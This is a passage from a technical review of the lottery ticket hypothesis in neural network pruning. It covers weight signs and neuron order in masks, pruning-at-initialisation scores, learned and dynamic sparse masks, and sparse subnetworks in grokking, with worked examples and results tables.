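Luck matters in this toy problem, since the sparse network succeeds from only a quarter of random starts. Extra inputs raise that to half, but the larger network does better because it can correct a bad sign, not because it contains more lucky signs. Gadhikar and colleagues also proved that no smooth reparameterization of the weights can make the one-input network succeed when w starts negative, since the gradient vanishes as w reaches zero. On ImageNet, Sign-In raised the accuracy of a randomly masked ResNet-50 from 71.6% to 72.2%, which is still 2.5 points below AC/DC.

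The missing connections seem to matter in practice too. When Nittala and colleagues tracked ResNet-18 during AC/DC training, most of the surviving weights had their final signs by the end of warmup. Later sign corrections happened mainly in phases when all the weights were present.

This account did not yet explain why *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* found that weights' signs from early in training were of so little use. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation layers. The scaling values in these layers start at 1 and almost always stay positive, so only their sizes carry information. Oh and colleagues therefore changed the training that produces the mask. At each step, the network uses a random mixture of its current normalisation values and their starting values, so it learns to work with either. A network with entirely new values can then reach nearly full accuracy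 using the resulting mask and signs.

This evidence partly supports the sceptics. A subnetwork can train well without its original weight values, but purely random values are not enough. The signs that help most in large networks come from training the full network, so their success is not evidence that the initial weights were lucky. In a ResNet-50 that keeps 10% of its weights, these signs amount to roughly 2.5 million bits, in addition to any information in the mask.

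### Neurons in a different order

New weights can also fail because the mask fits a different arrangement of neurons. Suppose a task needs one hidden neuron to respond to the first input and another to the second. In network A, neuron 1 responds to the first input and neuron 2 to the second. Network B starts from different random weights, and training moves it towards the same solution with the two roles swapped.

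| | Weights into neuron 1 | Weights into neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, trained | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Mask from A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Network B, early in training | −0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, −0.2 |
| B with A's mask | −0.1, 0 | 0, −0.2 |
| Mask with the neurons swapped | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B with the swapped mask | 0, 0.4 | 0.5, 0 |

A's mask deletes B's two useful weights. It leaves each neuron with one input and a negative weight, the same situation the one-neuron network could not recover from. Swapping the two halves of the mask keeps the useful weights, and the new starting values work well.

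The table gives results from Adnan and colleagues, who rearranged masks in this way, with 10% of the weights remaining and every network rewound to epoch 25. The last column shows what share of the gap between new weights and the ticket was closed by rearranging the masks.

| Network and task | Ticket | New weights, mask unchanged | New weights, mask rearranged | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
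| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 45% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 85% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 86% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 59.4% | 61.3% | 33% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.7% | 64.8% | 66.4% | 27% |

The percentages in the last column are rough, particularly where the gap is small. In a separate set of runs on the first network, described earlier, rearranging the neurons closed only 28% of the gap. Still, the order of the neurons clearly accounts for part of the harm, and most of it in the two best cases. On the harder tasks much of the gap remains, either because the matching was poor or because something else is missing.

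Rearranging the mask at step 0 raised ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 88.5% to 88.6%, and the ticket itself reached only 89.5%. One likely reason for the small gain is that SGD noise can still change which neuron learns which feature, so there is no settled order for the mask to match.

Five networks with different starting weights and rearranged masks disagreed with one another on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.5% for five tickets. As an ensemble, they reached 91.8% accuracy, slightly above the tickets' 91.4%, although each was less accurate than a single ticket. So a mask can provide useful structure without making training converge on one particular set of predictions.

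### Differences between types of network

Kuhn and colleagues examined which parts of a ticket matter in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single number. Every prediction uses weights drawn at random from the resulting distributions. The aim is to estimate how uncertain the network's predictions are, but training takes several times as long as for a standard network. If a ticket depended on exact starting values, one might expect this randomness to reduce its advantage. But this is a mild test, because the starting spread was only 1% of the usual scale of the weights.

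The team redrew the starting weights in Bayesian and ordinary versions of their three networks. They also tried keeping the original starting weights and shuffling the mask in three ways. The first shuffled it across the whole network, so some layers could lose nearly all their weights. The second shuffled it with the same level of pruning in every layer. The third shuffled it within each layer, so each layer kept its original share of weights.

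In ResNet18 and VGG11, the first two kinds of shuffling removed the ticket's advantage. Shuffling within layers did much less damage, and redrawing the weights did slightly less than that. So in these networks, much of a ticket's value comes from how many weights each layer keeps, less from which ones it keeps, and little from their starting values. This is close to Liu and colleagues' view of pruning as a search for architectures. In the vision transformer, which had already proved sensitive to new weights, every kind of shuffling did about as much damage as redrawing the weights.

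Kuhn and colleagues also copied tickets from ordinary networks into Bayesian ones. This gave nearly the same accuracy as finding tickets in the Bayesian networks directly, except in the transformer, and it cut computing time by up to half. All these results come from CIFAR-10. Vision transformers are usually pretrained on much larger datasets, so the transformer's dependence on its starting weights may be partly due to a lack of data.

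### An experiment to separate the explanations

A ticket might do better than a network with new weights because of lucky values, good signs, the order of its neurons, or information leaked from the trained network. Applying several changes to the same ticket in one experiment could separate these explanations. The experiment should use a network large enough that original and new weights give different results after rewinding, the usual learning rate, and enough pruning that random masks fail.

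| Change to the ticket | What it tests | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs, redraw the sizes | Signs | Accuracy stays at the ticket's level |
| Use new weights, rearrange the mask to match | Neuron order | Accuracy rises to the ticket's level |
| Keep the ticket, penalise a return to the old solution | Leaked information | Accuracy falls to the level of new weights |
| Find a new mask for each of many random starts, with the same penalty | Lucky values | Some starts do much better than others, repeatedly |

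The signs must come from the same training step as the ticket's weights, because signs from the end of training would leak information about the solution. A rearrangement based on two fully trained networks would also leak information, but Adnan and colleagues found that neurons can be matched earlier in training, which would reduce the leak. Each change also needs a control with new weights and an unchanged mask, to show whether the penalty simply makes training harder.

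Researchers have tried most of these changes separately, but the results are hard to compare because the networks, starting points and training methods differed. The best evidence so far supports leaked information, since the penalty that Maene and colleagues applied to ResNet-20 removed the original weights' advantage. The last row matters most for the original idea of luck, since Frankle and Carbin repeatedly found winning tickets from different random starts, which suggests that the starts differ little.

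## Whether a trainable subnetwork can be found without first training the whole network

Researchers found nearly every mask described so far by first training the full network, usually many times. A network with 10% of its weights needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic at each training step, so if a good mask were available at the start, the whole job would take about a tenth of the arithmetic of training the full network once. Iterative magnitude pruning takes ten rounds to get down to about that size. Even on hardware that skipped every pruned weight, those rounds would take about as much arithmetic as training the full network 4.5 times.

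The competing views imply different answers. If lucky starting weights make a subnetwork trainable, a good enough measurement of the untrained network might find it. If trainable subnetworks form early in training, a search before training should fail in large networks, but one a few thousand steps in might succeed. If a mask works because it carries information about the trained network, a quick measurement should fail at either point. Researchers who train masks on frozen weights already treat the search as a form of training, and structured pruning hardly needs a search.

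### Scores for an untrained network

Pruning at initialisation gives every weight a score before training, deletes the weights that score worst and trains the rest once. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed the first method of this kind. They imagine a switch c on each connection, so that its weight becomes c × w, with c = 1 when the connection is present and c = 0 when it is gone. Measuring the effect of every switch exactly would mean running the network once per weight, or millions of times. They instead calculate how fast the loss changes as c moves away from 1, which takes a single gradient calculation for all the weights together. This rate is the weight times its gradient g, so the score is

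|w × g|,

and SNIP removes the weights with the lowest scores. A high score means that the connection strongly affects the loss, for better or worse, and Lee and colleagues argue that training needs to keep such connections in order to adjust them. They compute the scores from one batch of 100 or 128 examples.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has a SNIP score of 0.01, and a weight of −0.1 with a gradient of 0.3 has a score of 0.03. If only one of them can stay, SNIP removes the 0.5 weight, while magnitude pruning keeps it.

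Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, objected that an untrained network's loss is no better than chance, so there is little point in preserving it. They also noticed that SNIP, with 1% of the weights remaining, tended to delete nearly all of one layer. Their own method, GraSP, tries to preserve the speed of learning. For a small step of gradient descent, the loss falls in proportion to g·g, the squared length of the gradient. Deleting a weight w changes g·g by about −2w × (Hg). Here H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each weight's gradient changes as any other weight changes, and (Hg) is the entry for w when H multiplies the gradient. The score is

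−w × (Hg).

A positive score means that deleting the weight should speed up learning, so GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores. In the example, suppose H is 0.1 for each weight with itself and 0.2 between the two weights. Removing 0.5 would cut g·g from 0.090 to 0.041, whereas removing −0.1 would raise it to 0.098. GraSP therefore removes −0.1, while SNIP removes 0.5.

SynFlow, which comes from *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020), uses no training data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input made entirely of ones and adds up the outputs to get a total, R. The score is

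|w × ∂R/∂w|,

and SynFlow removes the lowest. In a simple network, this score adds up all the paths from input to output that use the connection, counting each path as the product of the sizes of its weights. Suppose the two weights in the example lead from one input to separate hidden neurons, whose outgoing weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The scores are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so SynFlow removes 0.5.

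SynFlow is meant to prevent layer collapse, in which pruning deletes a whole layer and cuts the input off from the output. Every path crosses every layer once, so the scores in each layer add up to the same total, 0.14 in the example. When a layer has few weights left, each of them has a high score, so SynFlow is less likely to prune it. This only works if the scores are recalculated as weights are removed, so SynFlow prunes in 100 small rounds, with no training in between.

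| Method | Score | Removes | Score of 0.5 | Score of −0.1 | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Size of w | Lowest | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| SNIP | Size of w × g | Lowest | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| GraSP | −w × (Hg) | Highest | −0.031 | 0.0034 | −0.1 |
| SynFlow | Size of w × ∂R/∂w | Lowest | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

### How far the scores can prune

The three original papers reported good results. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept 20% of the weights of VGG-16 on ImageNet and lost only 1.6 points of accuracy. But on tasks larger than MNIST, none of the papers compared its method with magnitude pruning after training. Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin made that comparison on four image classifiers in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*. They also tested random pruning and magnitude pruning on the untrained network. Their benchmarks were rewinding and magnitude pruning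 after training, both done in a single step because the early methods cannot train between rounds of pruning.

The table gives the smallest share of weights with which each method still reached full accuracy.

| Network and task | SNIP | SynFlow | Magnitude pruning after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 41% | 41% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 10.7% | 21% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Trivial levels only | Trivial levels only | 26.2% |
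| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Trivial levels only | Trivial levels only | 32.8% |

Random pruning kept full accuracy on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 only when at least 80% of the weights remained. For VGG-16, this is far above the 16.8% boundary that Frankle and colleagues reported in their work on rewinding, perhaps because the two papers used different limits for an acceptable drop in accuracy. The 41% is therefore best compared with the other figures from the same experiments.

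The early methods generally beat random pruning, but none was best in every case. Magnitude pruning of the untrained network, the simplest method, was the most accurate on ResNet-20. On VGG-16, it came within 0.4 percentage points of the best method's accuracy, and GraSP came within 0.9. GraSP was the least accurate at moderate pruning levels, but it overtook the others on ResNet-20 once fewer than about 2% of the weights remained. By then, all of the methods had lost a lot of accuracy.

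### Layers, not individual weights

To find out what information the scores contain, Frankle's team altered the pruned networks before training them. In one test, they randomly shuffled the mask within each layer, which preserved only the fraction of weights kept in that layer. In another, they reinitialised the network with new starting weights. In a third, they inverted the scores, keeping the weights that each method ranked worst.

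| Method | Mask shuffled within layers | New starting weights | Scores inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | No loss | No loss | Accuracy falls |
| GraSP | No loss | No loss | No change |
| SynFlow | No loss, sometimes a gain | No loss | Accuracy falls |
| Magnitude, before training | No loss | No loss | Accuracy falls |
| Magnitude, after training | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Not reported |

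If shuffling does no harm, which weights a method chose within a layer does not matter. The early methods contributed only how much to prune from each layer, and random pruning in the same proportions would have worked as well. For magnitude pruning, these proportions come from the usual scaling of starting weights, which are smaller in wide layers. When the team gave every layer weights of the same typical size, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

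The results also cast doubt on the reasons given for each score. GraSP is meant to keep the weights that help gradients flow, but keeping the weights it scores as most harmful to the flow worked equally well. SynFlow tends to remove whole channels, which shuffling prevents. Once it deletes a neuron's outgoing weight, fewer paths pass through the neuron, so its incoming weights score lower and are more likely to be deleted next. On VGG-16 with 6.9% of the weights remaining, SynFlow had removed 52% of the channels, compared with 11% for SNIP. Shuffling reduced SynFlow's figure to 0%. On the two smaller ResNets, shuffled SynFlow masks trained to higher accuracy than the unshuffled ones under very heavy pruning.

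*Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) analyses the limit of infinitely wide layers, where a pruning mask approaches a fixed map of how densely different neurons connect. The map is uniform for magnitude pruning, as the shuffling test would suggest, but uneven for SNIP and GraSP, which keep more connections for some neurons than for others. This unevenness did not, however, make the networks in the shuffling test any more accurate.

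Pruning scores perform poorly on untrained networks either because the scores themselves are poor or because there is too little to measure before training. To find out which, Frankle's team trained each network for k steps, applied the scores, and then trained the pruned network for a full schedule. Magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow all improved as k grew, and they became sensitive to shuffling. Random pruning did equally badly at every k, so the extra training alone did not explain the improvement. Magnitude pruning and SNIP eventually came close to the accuracy of rewinding, with SynFlow slightly lower.

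Masks found by magnitude pruning improved slowly during training. ResNet-20's weights from step 1,000 train to high accuracy with a mask taken from the end of training, but magnitude pruning did not find an equally good mask until step 25,000, about 40% of the way through. The corresponding steps were 2,000 and 26,000 on VGG-16, and 1,000 and 36,000 on ResNet-18. This is a problem for training briefly and then pruning, because the early weights are good enough but their magnitudes don't yet reliably indicate which ones to keep. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and prunes gradually during a single run, so that the pruning scores can change as the weights do.

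### The information in a mask

*No Free Prune*, by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, offers a theoretical reason why such masks exist but are hard to find. It builds on a theorem called the law of robustness. Suppose a network with p weights learns n noisy training examples, each with d input values. Suppose also that it fits them so closely that its average squared error is lower than the noise alone would produce, by a margin ε. It must then have memorised some of the noise. The theorem shows that, with high probability, the steepest part of the network's function has a slope of at least about

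ε × √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The slope is the change in output per unit change in input. A very steep function can change its answer when the input barely changes, so it probably generalises badly. With a quarter as many weights, the minimum slope doubles.

For pruned networks, the new theorem replaces p with an effective parameter count,

p_eff = I(m; D) + E‖m‖₀,

again ignoring constants and logarithms. E‖m‖₀ is the average number of weights that the mask keeps. I(m; D) is the mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, which measures in bits how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero if the mask does not depend on the data. Its upper limit is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of possible masks. For ResNet-20, with 274,000 weights, the limits are as follows.

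| Weights remaining | Weights kept | Most bits the mask can carry | Bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137,000 | 274,000 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 27,400 | 128,500 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 2,740 | 22,100 | 8.1 |

Two sparse networks with the same number of weights can differ in capacity, depending on how their masks were chosen. A mask that comes from training acts like an extra set of binary parameters, which matter more as fewer weights remain. If the mask was chosen without data, the network's capacity comes only from its remaining weights.

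On this account, good tickets exist among the vast number of possible masks, but identifying one requires information about the data. Trying every mask and keeping the best would not be an exception to the theorem, because that choice would itself depend on the data. The theorem does not show that finding a good mask requires training the full network, so a method that learns the mask from the data with less computation would be consistent with it.

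The assumptions are reasonable for image classifiers and doubtful elsewhere. Classifiers see the same pictures many times and usually memorise some noise. Large language models see most of their text only once, and Kumar, Luo and Sellke acknowledge that their theorem does not cover them. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any function without steep slopes gives nearly the same output for almost every input, as happens with random noise in many dimensions. Photographs have much more structure than noise, so they may not satisfy this condition. The theorem's requirement of high mutual information is also necessary but not sufficient, since a mask that stored the training labels in some useless pattern would meet it and train no better.

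The theorem may point to the right cause, but the effect it predicts also seems too small to explain why VGG-16 needs 41% of its weights with an early mask and 6.9% with a late one. In the exact version of the theorem, each kept weight counts for log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε) bits, where W limits how far apart two settings of the weights can be and J limits how strongly they affect the output. A mask that keeps 6.9% of the weights can carry at most about 5.2 bits per kept weight. If each kept weight counts for 20 bits, the mask raises the effective count by at most 26%. Explaining the gap would require roughly a sixfold increase, which is possible only if each weight counts for about one bit.

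The experiments are consistent with the theory but test it only weakly. Measuring mutual information exactly is feasible only in tiny networks. In one with 21 parameters and six training examples, masks from iterative magnitude pruning and magnitude pruning after training contained more information about the data than masks from SNIP and GraSP. For larger networks, Kumar, Luo and Sellke measured how much random noise a pruned network could memorise. Subnetworks from iterative pruning memorised more than equally sparse ones from methods that prune before training, both on synthetic data and on noisy versions of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, a subnetwork that is easier to train would also memorise more, regardless of how much information its mask contains about the data.

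### Searching for the whole mask at once

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, by Arora and Teuscher, reported in December 2025 that a mask can be learned from the data with far less computation than rewinding requires. They attribute the failure of SNIP and GraSP to scoring weights one at a time. When two connections do the same job, each can look dispensable, although deleting both does harm. SNIP is meant to preserve the loss and GraSP the gradient, but on an untrained VGG-16 their masks often did so less well than rewinding's masks, even though rewinding isn't designed to preserve either.

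Concrete Ticket Search works as follows:

1. Train the full network briefly (7.5 of 160 epochs for ResNet-20) and freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight the same probability α of staying, equal to the share of weights to keep.
3. For each batch of examples, draw a soft mask with values between 0 and 1, run the masked network, and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent.
4. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train them for the remaining epochs.

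The soft mask gives each weight the value

s = σ((ln(α/(1 − α)) + noise)/τ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ is set to 2/3. Gradient descent can adjust the probabilities directly, as with Tsayag and Lindenbaum's gates.

The search does not try to make the masked network accurate. It tries to make its outputs resemble those of the frozen full network, by minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

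Σ q × ln(q/p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the full and the masked network give to each class, and the sum runs over the classes. Suppose the full network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1. A masked network that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.04, and one that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.31. A second term in the search pushes the expected number of weights down to the target. The method automatically rescales this term to pull as hard as the first one, so nobody has to tune the balance.

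The table shows the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights remaining. The quick version searches for 20 epochs instead of 160.

| Method | Epochs, including the search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.3% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, quick | 180 | 79.0% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.6% |

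With 0.7% of the weights, the new method reached 74.0% accuracy in 8 minutes, while rewinding reached 68.3% in 95 minutes. It also passed the shuffling test, even in a version that searched the untrained network. In that version, new starting weights reduced accuracy too. Frankle's team had wondered whether any method could pick out specific weights at step 0, and this one evidently can. The earlier methods therefore failed this test at least partly because of their scores, not just because they pruned too early.

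Still, none of these subnetworks is a winning ticket, since the full ResNet-20 scores 92.1%. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that their method cannot match rewinding at the sparsity levels where rewinding loses no accuracy. On ResNet-50 with 10% of the weights, their method scored 66.3% in 20.7 hours, compared with 71.3% in 35.2 hours for rewinding and 74.8% for the full network. To save time, the comparison removed more than half the weights per round, and rewinding might have scored higher with more gradual pruning.

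The saving is also only relative to rewinding. The search runs data through the full network, so each of its epochs takes at least as much computation as an epoch of normal training. The quick version takes 180 epochs in all, while training the full network takes 160. On hardware that skipped pruned weights, the quick version would need roughly a fifth of the computation of full training, which would be a large saving if the resulting network were as accurate.

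### Changing the mask during training

Dynamic sparse training keeps the network sparse throughout training but changes the mask along the way. RigL, the best-known version, starts from a random mask. At regular intervals, it removes the active weights with the smallest magnitudes and activates the same number of inactive ones with the largest gradients. An older method, SET, picks the new connections at random.

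This avoids searching for a trainable subnetwork but does not necessarily produce one, since RigL's final mask lost accuracy when Gadhikar and colleagues retrained it from new random weights.

*One Loop, Two Gains* points out that every RigL mask update needs gradients for the inactive weights, so those steps compute gradients for the full network. According to *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, RigL needed five times the usual training to match pruning after training. In *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026), RigL's accuracy with 5% of the weights remaining varied by 2.5% depending on how the random starting mask spread connections across the layers.

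The newest methods narrow the gap by briefly training more weights than the final network keeps. Nittala and colleagues developed ARC, a version of AC/DC that needs less computation. It warms up with all the weights and later restores only the pruned weights with the largest gradients. In the best version, restored weights start from zero, so the current gradient determines their signs. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 5% of the weights remaining. The full network usually reaches about 76% accuracy.

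| Method | Accuracy | Training computation (full network = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| RigL | 69.7% | 0.13 |
| ARC | 73.1% | 0.24 |
| AC/DC | 73.1% | 0.53 |

ARC matches AC/DC with less than half the computation, but RigL uses even less. These savings are theoretical, because the software still stores all the weights and multiplies the missing ones by zero. On a small vision transformer with half its weights, ARC scored 77.8% on ImageNet and RigL scored 76.3%.

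RigL has worked less well on language models. Researchers score these models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In *SHUFFLESPARSE* (2025), a full model had a perplexity of 22.2 on Wikipedia text. RigL nearly matched that with 60% of the weights, but its perplexity rose to 29.9 with 20% and 53.8 with 10%. Nittala and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 20% of its weights and got a perplexity of 21.3 with ARC and 23.1 with RigL, though they ran each method only once.

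*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason for the difficulty. Most language models are trained with Adam, which sets the step size for each weight from a running record of its gradients. A newly activated weight has no record, and with Adam's usual settings its first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. The loss jumps after each change of mask and takes time to recover. Their method, SMET, gives each new weight a ten-step warmup and raises the learning rate for the whole sparse network. The table gives perplexities for a LLaMA-style model with 350 million weights.

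| Weights remaining | Fixed mask | RigL | SET | SET with warmup | SMET (SET with warmup and higher learning rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.9 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.6 |
| 30% | 23.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 28.9 | 27.9 | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| 10% | 27.4 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 25.9 |

Without the repairs, changing the mask was worse than keeping it fixed. With the warmup, the two were about equal, though changing the mask was slightly worse at three of the four levels. SMET clearly outperformed the fixed mask only after its learning rate was raised, and the fixed mask did not get that increase. So it is uncertain how much of the final gain comes from finding better connections. SMET also did better with random new connections, which don't require gradients for the inactive weights, than with RigL's gradient-based choices. Xiao and colleagues found that the gap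 between sparse and full models shrank as models grew from 130 million to a billion weights.

### Results that would settle the question

One successful method would be enough to show that a search requiring little computation is possible. It would have to reach full accuracy where random and shuffled masks fall short, for example on VGG-16 with 6.9% of its weights or ResNet-50 with 33%. The search and training together would also have to take less computation than training the full network once, at least on hardware that can skip pruned weights. SNIP uses little enough computation but is not accurate enough, and Concrete Ticket Search chooses specific weights but has not reached full accuracy either. Finding such a subnetwork at step 0 would support Frankle and Carbin's original hope, while finding one only after a few thousand training steps would suggest that trainable subnetworks form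 early in training.

Continued failure would prove less than success, because someone could always invent a better score for choosing weights. A more informative experiment would fix the early weights and the number of weights to keep, then give the search increasing amounts of data and computation. If its masks matched the performance of those found by rewinding only when the search used as much computation as full training, that would suggest that the information in the mask can't be obtained without full training.

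The explanation in *No Free Prune* makes a more specific prediction, because the mutual information it uses is between the mask and particular training examples, including their noise. Researchers could split a dataset in half, find a mask by rewinding on one half, and train the subnetwork on the other. The mask would then contain almost no information about the noise in the second half. If the subnetwork still matched a full network trained on that half, the mask's useful information would be about the task in general, and a search that uses little compute might find it from a small sample.

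## Whether sparse subnetworks explain grokking

It is easier to study what a useful mask contains for arithmetic than for recognising photographs, because researchers have worked out how some trained networks do arithmetic, while nobody can write down the ideal network for photographs. Small networks that learn arithmetic also show grokking, which means they fit their training data perfectly but generalise only much later. One explanation is that training needs the extra time to find a sparse subnetwork.

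The usual example is modular addition, adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 67, 50 + 30 gives 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low, which suggests that the network had only memorised its examples. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs of training on the same examples.

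The delay can be used to test the competing views. If a lucky subnetwork exists at the start, training it alone should remove the delay, and it should be distinguishable from other subnetworks before training begins. If the subnetwork forms during training, or if a mask works because it records a finished solution, masks taken during memorisation should be of little use. Timing alone can't distinguish between these last two possibilities.

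### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for such a subnetwork in a network trained on a task called (40,3) sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of three of them, always in the same positions. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights.

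They defined the active subnetwork as the k hidden neurons with the largest incoming weights, where k is the smallest number that leaves every prediction on a given set of inputs unchanged. During memorisation, the active subnetwork included a large part of the network. When test accuracy jumped, it shrank to 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two.

Eight neurons is a natural size for this task because the three relevant inputs, each 1 or −1, have eight possible combinations, and a separate neuron can detect each one. The neuron's weights on the three relevant inputs equal the combination it detects, its weights on the other inputs are zero, and it subtracts 2 from the weighted sum. A match gives 3 − 2 = 1. Any mismatch gives −1 or less, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neuron's output weight is the product of the three numbers in its combination. The table works through the input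 (1, −1, 1), whose product is −1.

| Combination detected | Weighted sum | Neuron's output | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, −1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This solution uses only 24 of the 40,000 weights into the hidden layer. Merrill and colleagues also found a version with 6 neurons, and speculate that their networks had learned one of the two. The match in size suggests this but doesn't establish how the networks compute parity. A version with 4 neurons exists, but training never produced it.

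The few neurons that eventually determined the network's predictions had about the same average norm (the length of a neuron's weight vector) as a random group of neurons for most of the memorisation phase. Shortly before the transition, their average norm began to grow rapidly while the other neurons' norms decayed. The same thing happened with weaker weight decay and with parity of four numbers.

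So grokking on this task ends with a sparse subnetwork dominating the network's predictions. But Merrill and colleagues identified the subnetwork's neurons after training, and did not reset them to their starting weights and train them alone. Their experiment therefore does not show that the subnetwork was a winning ticket. The size of its early weights also did not predict that it would become dominant.

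### Masks taken before and after generalisation

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, did run the retraining experiment. Their main network had 48 hidden neurons and learned addition modulo 67. It trained on 40% of a set of 2,211 additions that included each pair of numbers in only one order. Merrill and colleagues had noticed that a transformer could answer 30 + 50 before grokking if 50 + 30 was in its training data, and including only one order rules out this shortcut.

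Minegishi and colleagues removed the smallest 60% of a network's weights in one step at different points in training, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. They call the resulting subnetwork a grokked ticket if the remaining weights were chosen after the full network had generalised. With grokked tickets, the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy nearly disappeared. Subnetworks chosen before epoch 25,000 did not fully generalise, and their final accuracy tracked the full network's test accuracy at the time they were chosen.

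The team measured the delay as the time to reach 95% test accuracy divided by the time to reach 95% training accuracy. This ratio was smallest with 30% of the weights remaining. With 70% remaining, the ticket generalised more slowly, and with 10% it failed to generalise. Grokked tickets also shortened the delay in a transformer, on other modular operations, on sparse parity and on MNIST.

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether a ticket's smaller weight norm or its sparsity alone could explain why it generalises sooner than the full network. A ticket starts with a smaller norm because most of its weights are zero, so they scaled down a full network's starting weights until its norm matched the ticket's. The scaled network still generalised much later than the ticket. To test sparsity, they kept as many weights as the ticket has but chose them at random or with SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, which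 pick a mask before training. All of these networks did worse than the full network. The team concluded that the ticket's advantage depends on which connections remain.

The conclusion is reasonable for fixed masks, but other kinds of sparsity can speed up grokking even when no one selects a special subnetwork. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) describes transformers whose layers send each input through only some of several blocks, called experts. These transformers reached 99% test accuracy on modular addition after about 8,700 epochs, compared with about 24,000 for ordinary transformers. Dropout gave a similar speedup.

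The controls also don't show whether the starting weights matter, since none of them combines the ticket's mask with newly drawn weights. If such a network generalised just as quickly, the mask alone would account for the ticket's success.

### What the masks contain

In modular addition, the weights of a network that generalises rise and fall in regular waves as the input number increases. Minegishi and colleagues found these waves in grokked tickets after 2,000 epochs, when the full network's weights still looked random. They measured the pattern with an entropy,

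−Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the total strength at frequency i. The entropy is zero when a neuron's weights form a single wave, and log 2, or 0.69, when two waves share the strength equally. It fell much sooner in the tickets than in the full network.

The masks had periodic patterns too, which is the clearest sign that they carry information about the solution. Masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow had no such patterns. The network's first layer has 500 weights for each of the 67 numbers, so its mask alone has 33,500 entries and can hold up to 33,500 bits. Writing out all 2,211 answers takes only about 13,400 bits. The mask therefore had ample room to describe a method for computing the test answers, though it did not contain a copy of them, because the network never trained on them.

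Minegishi and colleagues also compared masks taken 2,000 epochs apart, using the Jaccard distance. Of the weights kept by at least one of the two masks, this is the fraction kept by only one. If one mask keeps weights 1, 2 and 3 and the next keeps 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 2/4, or 0.5. The masks changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy also changed fastest. The team reads this as evidence that finding a good structure drives generalisation. But a magnitude mask is calculated from the trained weights, so it would also change if training reached a new solution for some other reason.

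### Generalising by pruning alone

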